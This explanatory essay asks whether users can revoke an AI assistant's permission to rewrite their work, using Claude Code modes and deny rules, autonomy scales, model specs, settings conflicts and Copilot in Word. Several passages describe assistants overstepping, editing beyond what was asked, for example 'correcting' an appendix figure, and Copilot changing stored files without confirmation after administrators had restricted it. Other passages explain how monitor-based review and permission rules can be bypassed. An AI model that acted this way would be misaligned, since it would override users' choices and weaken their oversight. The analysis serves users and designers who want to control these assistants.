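# Should users be able to revoke an AI assistant's permission to rewrite their work?

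## What does it mean to let an assistant rewrite your work?

An AI assistant is software built on a large language model that can answer questions and act inside a user's files or accounts. Word processors, office suites and programming tools now include such assistants. Early versions mostly offered suggestions, which have no effect until the user accepts them. Many current ones can also edit the work directly, and the user reviews the change afterwards, if at all. Revocation means withdrawing this permission, so that the software blocks later edits. Whether users should always be able to do this depends a good deal on exactly what they have permitted, and product descriptions are vague about that.

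### One paragraph, five arrangements

Suppose an analyst, Maria, has drafted a quarterly report that includes the sentence "Sales in the north fell 12 per cent, mainly because the Leeds warehouse shut for six weeks."

In the mildest arrangement, the assistant can read the file but not change it. Maria asks whether the paragraph is clear, and the assistant answers in a side panel. She gives up some privacy, which matters if the figures are confidential, but she still decides every word.

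Next, the assistant suggests "Sales in the north fell 12 per cent after the Leeds warehouse shut for six weeks" as a marked change in the margin. The new sentence is shorter but makes a weaker claim, because it replaces the original's cause with a sequence of events. Maria can accept the change, take half of it, or leave it in the margin until Friday.

Under per-action approval, Maria asks the assistant to tighten the whole section, and it stops at each change for a yes or a no. On the page this looks much like suggesting, but the assistant can't continue until she answers, so the time she spends deciding between "after" and "because" delays the remaining edits. She still decides whether each edit happens, though the delay puts some pressure on her to approve it.

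With direct editing, the assistant replaces the text in the section itself. Maria decides whether to keep the new version, but she has to notice the change first, and "after" looks fine without the old sentence beside it.

Finally, Maria can grant a standing permission, which covers future actions of a certain kind until she withdraws it or it expires. For example, she asks the assistant to keep the report in line with the sales spreadsheet, and it edits the report overnight whenever the figures change. The paragraph may go through four versions before she next opens the file. She decides what the permission covers, how often to check the report, and when to end the permission, but she no longer decides on the wording of a particular sentence unless she looks for it.

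Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant for working on the files in a folder, has a set of modes close to this series. According to its documentation as of late 2026, plan mode lets the assistant read files and propose changes, but edits normally stay blocked until the user approves the plan. Manual mode stops before most edits. Accept-edits mode changes files in the working folder without asking, for users who prefer to review the changes afterwards. Auto mode replaces routine prompts with automated review, in which a second model allows or blocks actions.

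Automated review protects someone in Maria's position less than its name suggests. In auto mode, the second model mainly reviews shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and network operations. It doesn't review ordinary edits inside the working folder, so the assistant can rewrite an ordinary file there without a person or another model checking the change first.

### Six powers behind one switch

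A control that says only "AI on" or "AI off" can cover at least six different powers over Maria's report:

- Reading: the assistant takes in the draft, and perhaps the spreadsheet and emails around it.
- Suggesting: it proposes wording that has no effect until she accepts it.
- Editing: it changes the draft.
- Deleting: it removes a paragraph, an old version or a whole file.
- Running commands: it starts other programs, which may convert, move or overwrite files.
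- Publishing or sending: it posts the report or emails it to the board.

Maria could reasonably want the top two every day and never want the last one. Unlike editing, sending gives other people a copy, which she can't get back by changing a setting on her machine.

Products do separate these powers to some extent, though not always where a user would expect. Anthropic's accept-edits mode also approves common file commands inside the working folder, including ones that delete files and directories, so a programmer who turns it on to avoid approving changes of wording is no longer asked about some deletions either. Separating editing from running commands is harder. According to the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code, the assistant reaches files through both its built-in file tools and the shell commands it runs, and a control on one route does not automatically cover the other.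 If Maria blocks the editing tool but leaves commands unrestricted, a command can still overwrite her paragraph. A useful ban on editing has to cover any change to the file, whichever tool makes it.

There is some evidence that users already distinguish between the powers they give an assistant. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about the permissions they give to AI assistants. Participants were generally comfortable with bounded, low-risk access, but were stricter about sensitive data, privileged access, destructive actions and anything outside the intended task. These are self-reports from people who work in software, and some interviewees came from the researchers' own professional network, so they are weak evidence about what limits a novelist or an accountant would set. They do suggest that a single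 on/off switch would not let users express the limits they want.

Each power also needs two settings: what the assistant can touch and when it must ask. Teaching slides from the University of Texas at Austin pose these as questions for any permission system. Maria might let the assistant edit the draft without asking and the summary only if it asks each time, but keep it out of last year's accounts.

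### Permissions and instructions

A permission covers what the assistant may do, while an instruction is what the user asked it to do. A user who says "Tighten this paragraph" may have given the assistant permission to edit every file in the folder. If the assistant tightens the paragraph and then "corrects" a figure in the appendix, it has stayed within its permission but overreached, meaning it went beyond what the user asked for. Salerno and colleagues conclude that permission systems ought to mark the difference between permission and instruction, because an action can be allowed and still not be what the user meant.

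Another instruction, such as "don't touch the appendix", is a weaker way to close the gap than a permission rule. Anthropic states that a user's prompt only shapes what the model tries to do, whereas Claude Code, the software around the model, enforces permission rules. These rules can be allow, ask or deny rules, and the software checks deny rules first, so a deny rule overrides any conflicting allow rule. A deny rule is an enforced boundary, a limit that software outside the model applies regardless of what the model tries to do.

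Auto mode makes the distinction somewhat less clear. Its reviewing model treats a sentence such as "don't push" (don't upload the changes) as a reason to block matching actions until the user lifts the boundary. But Anthropic warns that the model rereads the sentence from the conversation at each check because the software doesn't store it as a rule. The boundary can therefore disappear when the software condenses a long conversation and drops the message containing it. For a hard guarantee, the company recommends a deny rule.

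Rejecting one edit is also different from revoking permission to edit. If Maria rejects "after", the assistant may still try "following". Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Revoking permission goes further and blocks later edits of that kind, whatever the approach.

Revoking an assistant's permission to edit is also a much smaller step than removing the assistant. Removal takes away the side panel, the answers about the spreadsheet and the marked-up suggestions along with the edits. If Maria revokes only editing, the assistant goes back to suggesting changes. Plan mode shows that, at least for programming, a product can let an assistant read and propose changes while blocking its edits.

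### Scales of autonomy

The best-known scale for ordering arrangements like these comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The scale has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no assistance. At level 2 it offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 only one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before going ahead. From level 7 it acts on its own. It always informs the human afterwards at level 7, only if asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human altogether.

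A newer scale, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), is based on the user's role. The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which a system is designed to operate without user involvement. At level 1 the user is an operator, who directs the work and calls on the assistant when needed. At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and can take over at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant, who gives feedback while the assistant leads. At level 4 the user is an approver, who hears from the assistant only when it is stuck or needs sign-off on a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can watch the logs and press an emergency off-switch. The paper describes the same model with the same tools at all five levels to show that developers choose how autonomous an assistant is, and that autonomy does not simply follow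 from capability.

Maria's report fits both scales roughly, and some of the placements are open to argument.

| Arrangement | What Maria still decides | Sheridan and Verplank | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and comments | Every word | Between 1 and 2 | 1, operator |
| Suggests | Whether to take the wording | 4, or 2–3 if it offers several versions | 1, operator |
| Edits after approval | Whether each edit happens | 5 | 1, or 2 if the assistant helps plan the job |
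| Edits directly | Whether the edit stays | 7, or 8 if she must ask what changed | 2, or 3 if the assistant leads |
| Edits unattended under a standing permission | The scope and end of the grant | 7 to 9, depending on what it reports | 4, or 5 if she has only logs and an off-switch |

The role names on the newer scale are easy to misread. Approving every edit does not make Maria an "approver", because the assistant rarely consults a user in that role. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets the five user roles beside a scale that names the AI's role instead. On that scale, an AI "consultant" acts only when a human invokes it, whereas a human "consultant" on the user scale advises an assistant that is running the job. A product's placement on the scale can also go out of date. Feng and colleagues used Microsoft Copilot to illustrate the operator level in June 2025, but Microsoft has since turned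 on by default a mode in which Copilot makes substantial changes to Word documents, as Maruccia reported in *Microsoft rolls out Copilot "vibe working" mode for Word, Excel, and PowerPoint*.

A more basic complaint is that a single scale from human control to automation assumes that more of one means less of the other. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) argues for treating them as two dimensions, so that a design can have high levels of both. An assistant that redrafts the whole report in a minute, marks every change and cannot touch the paragraphs Maria has locked would be highly automated and firmly under her control. Shneiderman supports this argument about design with examples such as cameras and elevators, but does not measure how people fare with writing assistants. If the argument is right, a user who wants to limit direct editing isn't necessarily asking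 for a less capable product.

Both scales also give an assistant a single level, even when its permissions differ from file to file. Say Maria's assistant edits the draft freely, asks before changing the summary, can read last year's accounts but not alter them, and has no access to the mailing list. Reporting the highest level that applies to any file would wrongly suggest that the assistant can change the accounts, while reporting the lowest would wrongly suggest that it can't change the draft. With six powers and four files, a full description needs 24 separate answers, each "never", "ask" or "go ahead". If Maria revokes editing on the summary alone, one of those answers changes, but the overall level may not.

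This matters in practice because people are starting to attach consequences to the number. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five user roles to help sort an organisation's AI systems by risk, with stricter governance at higher levels. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the maximum level at which a system may operate. A maximum is sensible for an outside assessor who worries about the worst case, but Maria can't use it to tell whether her accounts are safe.

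The same paper makes a more helpful distinction, between autonomy and agency. It treats agency as the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends partly on the available tools. A calculator program running unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. Maria lowers the assistant's autonomy when she switches from direct editing to per-action approval, because it must now involve her. If she revokes editing, the assistant can no longer change the file even if it asks, so she has lowered its agency.

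### The dispute

The main disagreement is over whether Maria may stop the assistant from editing her work directly, in a way that lasts and can be enforced, while keeping the rest of the product. This power falls between declining a single edit and giving up the assistant altogether, neither of which is the main point of dispute. Few people deny that she may decline a single edit. Per-action approval lets her refuse each one, and under direct editing she can usually type the old sentence back.

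Letting a user revoke permission to rewrite while keeping the rest of the assistant places three requirements on the maker. Her choice must carry over to the next session, the next document and the next update, which limits the maker's freedom to change how the product behaves. It must also hold on every route to the file, even when the model has misread her or lost the message in which she objected. Finally, the maker must support a version of the product that reads and suggests without editing, even if it considers that version worse. A company could offer a permanent, well-enforced off-switch for the whole assistant and still not let her turn off rewriting alone. It could also prompt her before every edit and say that she already has control, but Yan's study of 113 people supervising simulated assistants, summarised by Salerno and colleagues, found that participants had explicitly approved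 most of the overreach themselves.

Maria wants an assistant that can read her report and advise her on it but cannot change it until she says it can. The dispute is over whether she is entitled to that when the product's maker or her employer would prefer otherwise.

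## Who decides when the company, the administrator and the user disagree?

Several parties besides Maria have a say in what an assistant may do to her report: the developer that trained the model, the company whose product uses the model, the administrator of her employer's account, and anyone who writes the report with her. They use different controls, so Maria may never see that they disagree. She may only notice that the assistant has edited a file she thought she had blocked it from editing.

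### What each party controls and answers for

The developer shapes the model's behaviour in every product that uses it, through training and the terms on which it sells access. Anthropic describes itself as ultimately responsible for Claude in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It calls a company that builds on the model an "operator". Operators must agree to Anthropic's usage policies, and by doing so they take on responsibility for appropriate use of Claude on their platforms. They also build what Maria sees, including the edit button and the settings page, so they mostly decide whether she gets a control for revoking edits.

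The same company can train a model and make the product that uses it, as Anthropic does with Claude and Claude Code. As of late 2026, Anthropic starts interactive terminal sessions in Claude Code in auto mode unless someone has chosen a different setting, and it can turn auto mode off from its own servers.

The administrator decides for everyone on the organisation's account and can, for example, remove auto mode. Anthropic recommends organisation-wide settings for security policies and compliance requirements, which are roughly an administrator's responsibilities. Maria chooses how the assistant works within the limits the others have set. She is responsible for the report, since her manager will ask her about the Leeds warehouse regardless of who typed the sentence. Tom, a colleague who writes the section on the south, can also give an assistant instructions. He is responsible for his own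 section and perhaps for some of hers, since both names are on the cover.

The operator decides whether Maria can stop the edits, but she has to defend the wording. That gives her a strong but not conclusive claim to a veto over changes. People often answer for work that colleagues can alter, and a wrong figure in a published report is a problem for her employer as well as for her.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

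OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 edition) describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI wants to empower developers and users, prevent serious harm, and protect its own licence to operate. It accepts that these goals can conflict and tells the model to follow a "chain of command" when they do. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), the chain includes the Spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A "developer" here is a company that builds a product on the model, which Anthropic would call an operator. In an earlier edition, OpenAI's platform-level rules came first, then developers' instructions, then users' requests, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*.

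Under that order, Maria can change a default only where OpenAI and the developer have left it open. If the developer of her word processor has made direct editing the default, her request for suggestions should prevail. If the developer has told the model to edit directly whatever the user asks, that instruction overrides her request.

Anthropic's ranking is similar but looser. Claude should generally give most trust to Anthropic, then to operators, then to users. Operators can change or restrict the model's default behaviour. They can also stop users from changing it, and Anthropic gives the example of the language Claude replies in. Users can adjust whatever the operator leaves adjustable. But Anthropic says the ranking is "not a strict hierarchy". Users are entitled to some things that operators cannot override, and an operator that asks for clearly harmful behaviour loses some of the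 model's trust.

Operators can stop users from changing Claude's behaviour, which seems to let them tell Claude to keep editing Maria's report directly after she has asked for suggestions only. Anthropic also wants Claude to follow restrictive or unusual instructions when there is plausibly a legitimate business reason, even an unstated one, and to give operators less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm grows. A company that sells automated invoice cleaning has an obvious reason to insist on direct edits, but it is harder to think of one for a company whose software helps people write novels.

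Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to respect the user's right to decide about "things within their own life and purview". A novel is within the novelist's purview, but a quarterly report that an employee writes on company time and a company account may not be within the employee's. The same sentence also protects the operator's right to make reasonable product decisions without giving reasons, and revoking the assistant's permission to edit could fall under either right. Anthropic calls the question of how much latitude to give users "frankly, a difficult one".

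Another passage in the constitution indirectly supports Maria. Anthropic wants Claude to comply when the company genuinely asks it to pause or stop an action, because stopping is rarely harmful and the ability to stop the model is an important safety mechanism. Much the same reasoning applies when a user wants the edits to stop, since stopping usually causes only some delay. But the passage is about Anthropic's own requests, and the company says elsewhere in the constitution that supporting human oversight does not mean doing whatever individual users say. The passage therefore doesn't promise Maria that Claude will stop when she asks.

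Operators can add to the uncertainty by writing vague instructions. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution*, a commentary, gives the example of an operator that tells Claude to speak only in formal English and a user who wants French. The instruction could be about tone, or it could rule out French, so the commentary advises operators to say whether users may change it. "Edit documents directly" is ambiguous in the same way, because it could set a default that Maria may change or one that she may not.

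Both documents also describe how the models are meant to behave. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic says Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. A ranking of instructions determines which instruction a model should follow when they clash, but it doesn't require anyone to build a setting that blocks edits. If Maria's word processor has no such setting, she can only ask the assistant in the chat not to edit her work, and the software won't enforce that request.

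### How settings resolve a conflict

Anthropic documents how Claude Code resolves conflicts between settings. For ordinary settings, the higher level overrides the lower ones. The administrator's managed settings rank highest, followed by options typed when the program starts, one person's settings for one project, the project's shared settings, and that person's general settings. If Maria's general settings turn on a cosmetic feature and the project's shared settings turn it off, the feature stays off.

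Permission rules work differently, because Claude Code combines the rules from every level. It checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, whichever level they come from. A user's own deny rule can therefore block something the project allows, although her general settings rank last for most other purposes. Similarly, an ask rule produces a prompt even where a more specific allow rule also matches. Anthropic also lets the most restrictive value win for a few settings that aren't permissions. According to Anthropic's *Settings reference*, when several levels cap how much reasoning effort the model may use, the lowest cap applies.

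Anthropic also protects users on shared projects. Suppose Tom adds rules to the settings file that everyone on the project uses. His deny and ask rules apply to Maria's assistant immediately because they can only restrict it, but his allow rules don't apply until she accepts a prompt saying that she trusts the folder.

The starting permission mode is less well protected because it follows the ordinary ranking. If Maria's general settings start each session in Manual mode and Tom's shared settings start it in accept-edits mode, Tom's choice prevails, and the assistant edits without asking until she notices and switches. Anthropic's software ignores a shared setting that would start sessions in auto mode, but it then uses the built-in default instead of Maria's preference. In recent versions, that default is auto mode for terminal sessions, so her session can still start in auto mode. A deny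 rule on the folder would block the assistant's editing tools in any of these modes.

Users can install add-ons, which Anthropic calls mods, and some of these answer permission requests. Such a mod can approve an action that the user's deny rule refuses, but by default only if the machine has no managed settings and the user isn't logged in to a Team or Enterprise account. A user without an administrator therefore has a weaker deny rule, although she did choose to install the mod.

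Administrators can also set aside users' refusals. Normally, users must follow an administrator's denials and can add their own. But Anthropic offers a managed setting that stops user and project settings from defining any allow, ask or deny rules. With it on, Maria's deny rule for her folder no longer counts. The most restrictive rule still applies, but only among the administrator's own rules.

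Ignoring users' allow rules makes sense because they could widen access that the organisation wants narrow. That reason doesn't apply to their deny rules, which only narrow access further. An administrator might still want uniform behaviour, since one user's deny rule can break an automated job that runs on many machines. Yet Anthropic keeps the user's stricter choice for some other settings. According to Anthropic's *Managed settings*, a user can turn off the tool that publishes pages to the web, and no higher level can turn it back on. Anthropic could treat a user's refusal of edits the same way.

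A company that builds its own product with Anthropic's toolkit can also affect whether Maria's rules apply. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that the company can choose which settings files its product loads, and rules in a file it leaves out don't apply. Managed settings, which the administrator controls, load regardless of the company's choice. The company can therefore leave out a user's refusal but not an administrator's.

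In some products, changing modes overrides limits the user set earlier. Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety* describes a list of commands that the company's coding assistant, Agentforce Vibes, may run without asking. In July 2026 the product also had a "Bypass" mode that ran every action regardless of the list. A user who kept the list short so that the assistant would ask about everything else loses that protection when she switches to Bypass.

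### One folder, four decisions

Suppose Maria and Tom share an assistant. The company ships it with direct editing turned on, and the administrator allows this. Maria denies it permission to edit the folder that holds her final figures. Tom then asks the assistant to correct a typo in a file in that folder.

| Rule | What happens to the file | Whose choice decides |
|---|---|---|
| Most restrictive wins | The assistant leaves it alone, though it can suggest the correction | Maria's |
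| Administrator wins | The assistant edits it | The administrator's |
| Latest instruction wins | The assistant edits it | Tom's, until Maria objects again |

"Latest instruction wins" is the hardest of these rules to defend when several people are involved. It gives control to whoever typed last, so Maria would have to repeat her refusal after every request, including those made while she is asleep. The rule also depends on what counts as an instruction. Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions inside a document as information rather than as commands, so if Tom leaves his request as a comment in the file, it shouldn't override anything. If he types it to the assistant, he and Maria are both users, and a ranking of developer, operator and user can't be used to choose between them. The rule does suit one person changing her mind. If Maria denies editing on Monday and lifts the denial on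 Friday, Friday's choice should hold.

"Administrator wins" and "most restrictive wins" give different results only when the administrator permits something that the user has refused. If the administrator had closed a folder of audited accounts and Maria had tried to open it, both rules would keep it closed, and few people would think her choice should prevail. Anyone defending "administrator wins" therefore has to justify making edits that the user has refused. The case for that is weak here, because the administrator made a general choice for the whole organisation, probably without thinking about this folder, and "allowed" most naturally means "not forbidden".

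Under "most restrictive wins", a typing error stays in the file until Tom fixes it by hand or gets Maria to accept the suggestion. That delay does little harm, whereas an unwanted edit to final figures may go unnoticed until someone relies on it.

However, the rule gives a veto to anyone who can write a denial, and the veto stays in force after they stop paying attention to it. If Maria goes on leave for six months, the folder stays closed to the assistant and Tom may not know why. Blocking an edit can also be more dangerous than allowing it, for example when the edit would remove a password that someone has pasted into a shared file. "Most restrictive wins" is still the best default of the three, provided that Maria's denial covers only work she has some claim to and that somebody can lift it. The administrator is the obvious person to do that, but should make a visible decision about that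 folder rather than let a general permission cancel her refusal without anyone noticing.

### Work done on the employer's account

The employer's claim to the last word goes beyond technical control, because it pays for the account, sets the task and answers to customers or regulators for the result. Anthropic wants Claude to treat an operator's messages much like those of a relatively trusted manager or employer. This would support Maria's employer if it were the operator, but it may not be. If it bought a finished word processor, the operator is the software company, and the employer instructs the assistant mainly through the administrator's settings.

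The employer's claim is strongest when it wants to restrict the assistant. A firm can reasonably keep an assistant away from client files even if staff want its help. Compelling Maria to accept direct edits is harder to justify, because the employer can often get what it needs with a smaller demand. Say the finance team corrects a sales figure at eight and the report goes to the board at nine. Maria's refusal to allow direct edits could leave the old figure in place, and the employer is entitled to insist on the new one. It could tell her to accept the suggested correction by a quarter to nine, or link the figure to the spreadsheet so that it updates without changing her prose. Neither option requires her to let the assistant freely rewrite the paragraph about Leeds.

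That answer works less well at scale. If a retailer has 40,000 product descriptions and a supplier changes an ingredient, nobody can review the edits one at a time, so the retailer has a good case for requiring writers to let the assistant edit their text directly. The retailer should then also take responsibility for the wording, because it is unfair to override a writer's refusal and still hold her to account for the altered text.

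Drafts are a harder case. Maria's employer owns the account that holds both her rough notes and the finished report, but nobody else relies on the notes yet, so the employer loses very little if the assistant can't edit them. Its claim to decide gets stronger once other people depend on the text.

### When several people write one file

If Maria and Tom each have their own assistant, it matters which assistants Maria's revocation applies to: only hers, every assistant in the file, or any assistant that tries to edit her passages.

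The easiest version to justify is the narrowest, in which Maria decides what her assistant does, Tom decides what his does, and neither can take away the other's tools. Claude Code supports this, since a rule in Maria's general settings applies only to her. But Tom's assistant can still rewrite her paragraph. It can also rewrite forty pages in a minute without Tom reading any of them, whereas he would at least have to read her section to rewrite it by hand. This difference in effort weakens the argument that, because Tom could always have rewritten her work by hand, Maria should ask for control over the document rather than over assistants if she wants to keep him out.

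If a revocation binds only one assistant, anyone who meets a refusal can ask a colleague's assistant instead. A revocation that binds every assistant in the file would close that gap, and all the authors may want this for a contract or a set of exam questions. In a shared folder, a deny rule in Claude Code's project settings covers all collaborators who use the program there, but not assistants from other makers.

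The objection is that one author out of eight could switch off a tool that the other seven rely on and that one of them may need. A co-author with dyslexia who drafts through an assistant would lose much more than Maria would gain. A fair compromise would let any author freeze the assistant's edits to the whole file for a short time, such as a day, but require a decision by the file's owner or an agreement among the authors for a longer ban.

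Protecting only Maria's passages most closely matches control over the text to responsibility for it. This suits signed chapters, or a medical report in which each specialist answers for one part, and it doesn't restrict edits to anyone else's text. But it can be hard to decide which passages are hers. If she wrote the sentence about Leeds, Tom cut it in half and she restored a clause, they both have a claim to it. Claude Code's editing rules apply to files and folders rather than paragraphs, so its users would have to keep each author's part in a separate file.

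Even a perfect lock on Maria's words wouldn't fully protect their meaning. If Tom's assistant edits the definitions on page one to include Scotland in "the north", her sentence saying that sales in the north fell 12 per cent may become false, although nobody has changed a word of it.

Of the three, the narrow version should always be available because it does not disadvantage the other authors. Protecting passages makes sense when a document already has named sections that the software can track. When Tom's assistant reaches one of Maria's locked passages, it can leave a suggestion for her to accept or reject, so he can still use its help without overriding her wording. A change to a shared definition needs a further safeguard, such as a notice to every author whose section uses the term.

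## How far can users withdraw editing permission in today's products?

A rule such as "most restrictive wins" only helps Maria if her software lets her refuse. By late 2026, most of the big assistants offer some way to stop or slow direct edits. The scope of these controls varies a lot, even between versions of the same program, and makers often don't say how long a refusal lasts.

### Turning off editing in Word

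Microsoft's Copilot answers questions in a chat pane beside a Word document. Microsoft announced in a roadmap entry of 25 February, *Copilot can edit your document by default in Word* (2026), that this chat would edit the document directly by default. It promised that users could review and reverse every change and turn the feature off. General release followed on 22 April, as Chauhan (2026) announced in *Copilot's agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available*.

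Who got the new default is less clear. Chauhan, who runs Microsoft's Office products, named subscribers to Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Premium, and said Personal and Family subscribers could also use the features. Maruccia reported that Microsoft had turned them on by default for Personal and Family plans too. Someone on a Family plan may therefore want to check the Copilot pane before typing a request into it.

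According to Microsoft's undated support page *Edit with Copilot in Word*, users can turn editing off in the chat box and go back to ordinary chat. This would give Maria the partial withdrawal she wants, because she could still ask whether her paragraph about the Leeds warehouse is clear and copy across any wording she liked.

Microsoft doesn't say on that page whether the choice carries over to the next document or the next day. It tells users to turn editing off when they want Copilot to generate an image, which suggests that it expects people to turn editing on and off as they work. Such a switch satisfies the promise in the roadmap, but Maria might have to turn editing off again every day.

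There is better evidence about how long the choice lasts on the iPhone. Office Watch's *Copilot Can Now Edit Your Word Documents Directly on iPhone* describes a pen icon with an X beside it, which shows that Copilot will edit the document. Tapping the X returns Copilot to its non-editing mode. The site's reviewer then found no way to turn editing back on except by closing and reopening the document. This is annoying for anyone who taps the X by accident, but it is a bigger problem for Maria, because editing comes back when she reopens the file, whether or not she wants it.

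The switch can also get stuck with editing off. In *Word and Copilot*, a question posted on Microsoft's support forum on 3 May, Joy N (2026) reported that the Edit toggle had worked the day before but Copilot was now stuck on "Chat Only". The only reply was an AI-generated list of possible causes. One post can't show how common the fault is, and a stuck toggle doesn't harm the text, but it does mean that editing may sometimes be off without the user having chosen it.

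People with personal Microsoft accounts can also turn Copilot off entirely in Word on Windows and Mac by clearing the "Enable Copilot" checkbox. The checkbox applies to one app on one device, so someone who wants Copilot out of Word and Excel on both a laptop and a desktop has to clear it four times. Clearing it turns Copilot off for everyone who uses that device. Hiding the Copilot icon doesn't turn Copilot off, since other menus still lead to it.

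Word on the web, iOS and Android has no checkbox for turning off Copilot. Microsoft suggests changing the account's privacy settings instead, which also turns off text predictions, automatic image descriptions and several other features. Outlook works better because its Copilot switch follows the account across devices. Microsoft therefore knows how to build a lasting setting but hasn't built one for documents.

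### Shared files, comments and tracked changes

When Copilot edits a shared document using Work IQ, which draws on the user's files, emails and meetings, it must first show a preview in the chat and get the user's confirmation. Microsoft says the preview is meant to stop private material from reaching collaborators by accident. Office Watch says this safeguard covers every shared document, which is broader than Microsoft's wording.

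The preview would protect Maria from leaking an email into the report she shares with Tom, but it protects her less from unwanted rewording. If she hasn't shared the draft, or Copilot doesn't draw on Work IQ, Microsoft doesn't promise a preview, and the edit goes straight into the text.

Word's Track Changes, which marks edits so that someone can accept or reject them, is probably more useful to her. If she has turned it on, Copilot's edits appear as tracked changes. This nearly limits Copilot to making suggestions again, although she has to remember to turn on Track Changes and then read the marked edits.

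Microsoft has published two different accounts of what else Copilot can do with tracked changes and comments. According to the support page, Copilot can't turn Track Changes on or off, accept or reject tracked changes, or add or modify comments. If it edits a paragraph that has a comment attached, the comment may disappear. Maria could lose Tom's note asking her to check the 12 per cent figure, along with any sign that he had asked.

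On 8 April, *Copilot in Word* (Hendrich, 2026) announced that Copilot could turn on Track Changes and add, read, reply to and manage comments. These features were then in preview on Windows only. In an 8 June notice to administrators, Microsoft (2026) scheduled them for general release on Windows and Mac between early June and early July.

The dated notice is the better guide for those two platforms. The support page's list of limits is probably old, because the page still describes direct editing as "rolling out", while another roadmap entry, *Agent Mode in Word for Enhanced document editing* (2025), was marked "Launched" by 8 July 2026. The list may still be accurate for other platforms, since Office Watch gives the same limits for the iPhone. Neither announcement addresses the deleted comments. Until Microsoft does, anyone working on a heavily annotated document has a good reason to save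 a copy before asking Copilot for edits.

### Edits to files that nobody has opened

Users can also ask Copilot to change a document from Copilot's own window, outside Word. Microsoft announced at its 2026 Ignite conference that Word, Excel and PowerPoint were generally available inside Copilot, according to UA.News' *Microsoft makes Office apps available in Copilot*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. Maria's switch is in the Copilot pane in Word, and it isn't clear that turning it off would affect requests made elsewhere.

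An administrator who tested this arrangement in November was unhappy with the result, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site summarising a Neowin report. Users with a Business Premium subscription and a Copilot licence could type an instruction and have Copilot edit files stored in OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's online document storage services. Copilot could choose the file itself and change it without the user's explicit confirmation, and some of the edits seemed inaccurate.

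Copilot still made the edits after the administrator had turned off two related Copilot agents and disabled automatic approval of Copilot's actions. There seemed to be no setting that specifically stopped Copilot from changing stored files. The administrator eventually switched off Work IQ through the licences, and kept looking for a way to use Copilot's helpful features without letting it write to files.

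This is a second-hand account of one administrator's test on one organisation's set-up, and another administrator might know of a setting that this one missed. Microsoft had said in its notices about the new features that existing policies would continue to apply, and that access rights and retention rules for files would stay the same. But unchanged access rights don't really address the complaint. The administrator wanted staff to keep editing these files but the assistant to stop, and a rule about who can open a file can't achieve that if the assistant uses the user's own access rights.

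Microsoft seems to offer broader controls for at least some of this. *Improved capabilities for files with Copilot in OneDrive Web* (August 2026), a separate Microsoft notice, describes a preview that lets Copilot act on files without the user opening each one. Organisations can opt out, and the controls cover OneDrive and SharePoint together. But opting out also removes the finding and summarising, which the administrator wanted to keep.

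Copilot can now also change data in other companies' services through connectors, which link it to outside apps. Connectors could only read data until 1 December 2026, when Microsoft's release notes announced that they could also create, update and delete it. According to Xcelcor's *Copilot can now edit and delete data in your other apps* (2026), Copilot asks before each change by default, but a user can choose "Always allow" for a particular tool. Administrators can turn connectors off. An organisation that approved a connector when it could only read data should review that decision, because the same connector can now change and delete data.

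### How auto mode became the default

Claude Code has finer controls than Word, including deny rules, but it now asks for permission less often by default. When Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview, in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the program normally asked before every file write and shell command, and users had to turn on automated review if they wanted it.

On 7 August 2026 the company reversed this for its Pro, Max and Team plans, announcing in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions would start in auto mode from 14 August. It defended the change with tests in which the reviewing model stopped more dangerous commands than people did. It also stopped charging subscribers for the extra processing that the review uses, so they no longer had a financial reason to avoid auto mode.

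People who had never chosen a mode got a notice and the new default. Those who had chosen one might see a single prompt offering to switch them. Nothing changed where a Team administrator had already set the default. Anthropic left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers and for people who use Claude through its API or a cloud provider, to give administrators time to review it. The company said it planned to change their default too.

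On 22 October, Anthropic added that the following week auto mode would become the default for new sessions in "most Claude apps" on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the default changed for their organisations. This matters more for writers than the August change, since few novelists use a programming tool but many more might use a general Claude app.

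Claude Code users can leave auto mode with Shift+Tab in the terminal or a dropdown menu in the desktop app. This affects only the current session, so a user who wants future sessions to start in another mode has to change the default. Administrators can set the default for everyone with `defaultMode` or remove auto mode with `disableAutoMode`. Anthropic's October note gives no equivalent steps for apps other than Claude Code.

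Going back to Manual mode only restores the prompts, so a user who wants to block edits still needs plan mode or a deny rule. Leaving auto mode may also restore old permissions. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends very broad allow rules, such as one that lets any Python program run, because they would let commands skip review by a second model. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. Suppose Maria once clicked through a prompt and approved all Python commands. If she leaves auto mode to get more control over her files, a Python script could overwrite her quarterly report without a person or the second model checking it first. To prevent this, she would also have to delete the old rule.

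### Five assistants under test

Documentation only shows what a maker intends. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) of the University of Washington tested the controls on five commercial assistants in late May and early June 2026. They set up a new account for each assistant, then gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account and the desktop assistants access to a folder. They requested tasks under each available setting, then revoked the permission and repeated the request to see whether it failed, as it should.

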